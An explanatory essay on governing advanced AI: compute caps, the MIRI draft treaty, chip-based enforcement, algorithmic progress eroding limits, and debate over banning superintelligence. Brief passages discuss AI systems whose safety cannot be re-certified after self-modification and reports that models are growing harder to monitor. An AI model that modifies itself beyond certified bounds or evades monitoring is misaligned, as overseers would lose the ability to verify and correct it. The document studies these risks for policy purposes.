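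The proof covers only what the filter checks, so ten individually permitted doses in an hour could still kill the patient. Melo and colleagues warn that guarantees about single outputs can fail when a model runs in a loop, as agents do, and suggest forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. Engineers would also have to extend the filter to whole sequences of actions. They could do this for an insulin pump, but nobody knows how to write a filter that detects every harmful economic policy.

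A safety proof may also no longer hold after a system changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system certified as safe will still be safe after its next self-modification. Using another general AI to supervise the system would not help, because somebody would then have to certify the supervisor.

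CSER's reply applies here too. Designers could allow only changes that are proven to keep the system safe. They would have to reject many harmless changes that nobody could prove safe, and in Gumbau Mezquita's view such methods sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. That sacrifice may be acceptable to anyone who wants to limit AI.

In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes that the US government fund work on proving that AI systems have particular features, such as a working off-switch. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will help them prove more. But today's language models weren't designed to be checked this way, so for now regulators have to rely mainly on tests.

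### Abilities that appear after the tests

A test measures what a model can do with the tools and computation the testers gave it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose the best of several answers. Most of these raised benchmark scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using twenty times. Fine-tuning a model for these methods typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

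Test-time reasoning can have a large effect even without new training. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition when it answered each one once. With the same weights, it solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

Improvements added after training make it hard to enforce any limit that a model only just satisfies. If the law capped training compute at 10^27 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26 and then add a browser and better software. If these additions helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the model would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^27, but its recorded compute would hardly have changed. Testers can leave a margin for known improvements, but they have to guess how much margin the next one will require.

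AI systems can also help build their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure, so it is not an independent measurement.

Even if the figure is right, AI may not yet have sped research up much. If the work that AI leads takes no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, research runs 1.35 times as fast when AI leads 26% of the work. When AI leads 90%, research runs ten times as fast, and a regulator who needs a year to agree on a new threshold faces ten years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Experiments take computing time, so the real increase would be smaller. But most of it would still come late, as AI took over the last human tasks, and the small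 change before then could easily mislead regulators.

### Caps on computation

Regulators struggle to control software because anyone can copy it, but large amounts of computation need hardware that few companies can make. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that the American company Nvidia designs most leading AI chips, TSMC's factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs to make them.

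Developers can also estimate training compute before they begin. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that this makes them less likely to cross a compute threshold by accident than a threshold based on ability. A perplexity threshold lacks this advantage, because developers know the exact score only after they have trained the model.

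The first working compute threshold was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, according to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but did not forbid them. President Trump later revoked the order.

Aguirre proposes hard caps on computation in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter in the current web version of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. No AI output could draw on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no system could run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. When he published the essay in March 2025, nobody had trained a system with as much as 10^27 FLOP.

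The running-speed cap is high. It would take about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed to reach it, and those chips would use up the training cap in about four months. If a human-level copy needs 10^14 operations per second, as Karnofsky assumed, a single system could consist of a million copies and stay within the speed cap. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, but concedes they are too blunt to rule out every dangerous system. He relies on licensing and strict liability for the rest.

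The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* use a stricter count than usual, in which a model's total includes any computation that could have affected its output. If a developer uses a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP to write the training text for a small model, the small model's total includes that 9 × 10^26 FLOP. This closes a loophole, but the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material. A developer might therefore hire people to rewrite the text and argue that the count should start again.

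Aguirre would enforce the caps with security features in the chips, similar to those that lock a stolen phone. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. A signed reply from the chip could also show roughly where it is. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of a request, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres from the computer that sent the request, because no signal travels faster than light.

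### The agreement drafted at MIRI

MIRI's governance team would set the limits much lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its terms differ from Aguirre's in several ways:

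| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Lighter duties | Reporting above 10^25 | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 |
| Cap on running speed | 10^20 FLOP per second | None, but inspectors monitor how chips are used |
| Clusters outside close monitoring | Up to about 1,000 H100s | Up to 16 H100s |
| Research on better algorithms | No general ban | Banned if it advances towards superintelligence |

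The training limit would have blocked some models that anyone can now download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also want to stop before such a system exists, because once it does, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how developers train it.

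A group of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip ran at a third of its top speed, the group would take about three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and six years to reach 10^24. A cheat with a hundred hidden groups could reach 10^24 in about three weeks if the groups could work together without losing efficiency, which is hard over ordinary internet connections.

Governments would have to find the chips people already own as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They doubt that chips can yet be relied on to report on themselves, partly because an owner could decline to install the necessary update, so inspectors would need physical access at first. Aguirre thinks existing chips already have what a first version of his scheme needs, but that version relies on owners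 cooperating. A treaty between rivals has to work even when the owner is a government that wants to cheat.

The ban on research is the most controversial part of the agreement. Without it, developers could keep improving their algorithms until a permitted amount of training produced a forbidden level of ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, because these methods would suggest secret research.

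A ban on ideas would be far harder to verify than a ban on data centres. An idea for a better algorithm can be written in a notebook, and the ban would have to last as long as the treaty did. The ban might still slow progress, because researchers usually need large experiments to find out whether an idea works.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap allows ten times as much effective training after ln 10 / ln r years. Researchers disagree widely about r.

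Scher and colleagues use a figure of 3, which comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Ho and other researchers arrived at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put the results of many tests on a single scale. Scher himself, in a post titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), estimated 16 to 60 for the years from 2023 to 2025. The last column of the table shows how long a cap of 10^24 would take to permit what now requires 10^27:

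| Yearly gain | Source | Cap permits ten times as much after | 10^24 FLOP matches today's 10^27 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | Scher, low estimate | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | Scher, high estimate | Under 7 months | 1.7 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study looked at pretraining, while Scher included improvements that developers make afterwards. He also looked at the model that used the least training compute to match each capability level that others had already reached. Some of the reduction in compute probably came from training on the output of larger models, which would become harder if nobody could build larger models. Scher called his analysis quick and warned that it might contain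 major mistakes.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured algorithmic gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale, especially those from switching to the transformer, the design behind present language models. Small models had improved much more slowly. If that is still true, a low cap would lose its effect more slowly than these rates suggest. But researchers who could no longer train large models might put more effort into improving small ones.

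Even the slowest rate in the table, a threefold gain in training efficiency each year, would cause trouble for the MIRI agreement, because a single H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues fear that governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, and they consider such monitoring wrong even if it were possible. They also point out that progress comes in jumps. The transformer alone brought a gain of about 7.2-fold, or nearly two years' worth of average progress.

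An international agency could keep lowering the cap, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes, but it would have to act quickly. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. If the computation needed for a given result fell threefold each year, developers would need only about a fiftieth as much after that long. He accepts that caps may not stay useful for long and sees them mainly as a way to gain time.

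Governments could instead limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes reserving a minimum share of each company's computation for outside customers and another for safety research. If these were 70% and 20%, only 10% would be left for building more capable models. This would slow both training and the search for better algorithms. However, companies could generate training data in advance, and their staff would still find ways to run models more cheaply.

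Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make delay risky. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. If a regulator took a year to notice that a permitted model was dangerous, users might have had a similar open-weight model for most of that time. They can remove its safeguards, add tools and copy it, and no regulator can recall it. A cap therefore has to prevent anyone from training such a model.

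### Who would agree to stop?

A company that slows down on its own bears all the disadvantages, while its competitors share the benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some work anyway, but only for weeks or months. Countries face a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, China's leading company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

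Whether governments would join depends largely on whether they think anyone could control superintelligence. If they believe its owner could, each has a reason to build it first and to suspect the others of cheating. If they believe nobody could, they have no reason to prefer winning the race to losing it. Keep the Future Human describes a race between the United States and China as one to determine "which nation superintelligence gets first." The hardest case is a government that is unsure, because it may prefer taking a small chance of control to leaving that chance to an enemy.

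The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on how capable a system may be. He promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, and had said a few days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported.

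But his administration has shown that it can stop a model when it wants to. According to Miotti, the administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. The government acted on national security grounds, and it could use similar powers to enforce a limit if a president decided that superintelligence also threatened national security.

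The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. In its statement, China called the dialogue simply an AI dialogue. Neither country had agreed to any limits on AI. The channel could still help, because governments that have exchanged incident reports may find it easier to discuss inspections.

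Enforcing a limit would depend mostly on inspections. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they want each to be able to verify the other's compliance by its own means. These inspections would give each country a close look at the other's most valuable industry. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would risk leaking secrets, and would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI. They also admit that no government is yet ready to sign it.

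### Should a treaty ban superintelligence?

Miotti argues that governments should ban superintelligence by treaty because no technical method of controlling it is in sight. He thinks they could detect violations, since the largest data centres use as much power as a small city and are visible by satellite. He compares a ban with the control of nuclear weapons, noting that nobody has used one in war since 1945. In 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

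That comparison only partly supports him. Treaties and inspections helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, but India, Pakistan and North Korea still built the bomb. The world survived because the countries with nuclear weapons did not use them. If Miotti is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, a single successful violation might cause disaster. Satellites would also help less than he suggests, because they can show that somebody is building a data centre but not whether its chips are running a weather forecast or training a forbidden model.

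A veteran of the computer industry disputes the whole case in a reply in Persuasion. Intelligence, the author argues, is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so nobody can say when a machine has exceeded human intelligence. The author adds that programs have helped to write other programs for decades, and that nearly every process of improvement eventually levels off. The reply also argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. A system that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and a ban could prevent both.

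The objection about measurement is serious for a relative limit, but much less so for a treaty based on counting computation. Improvement may well level off, as predicted in the reply, but that is reassuring only if it happens before machines become too capable for people to control, and nobody knows where that point is. OpenAI's reports that its models are becoming harder to monitor cast doubt on the reply's claim that computers are easier to understand than ever because users can read a chatbot's reasoning.

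The argument about vaccines is the most persuasive, because delay could lead to deaths. The number of deaths would depend on what a ban allowed. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, which would put it well below the level at which the MIRI agreement requires permission. Scientists could therefore keep many of their most useful tools. They would lose any discoveries that only a more capable general system could make, and nobody can say in advance how much that would be. Scher and colleagues reply that an attacker could release a virus before anyone had made and distributed the vaccine.

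Other critics fear that a ban would strengthen authoritarian governments, because officials would track chips, watch researchers and decide who may train a model. Scher and colleagues accept the danger but think superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. They suggest keeping the officials' powers narrow and sharing control among countries. They expect the agreement to last for decades, and these safeguards could weaken in that time.

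If inspectors found a secret project, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and its members could then disrupt the project by other means. This might work against a small country. If the violator were the United States or China, the other members would have to choose between confronting a nuclear power and letting the project continue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might then consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.
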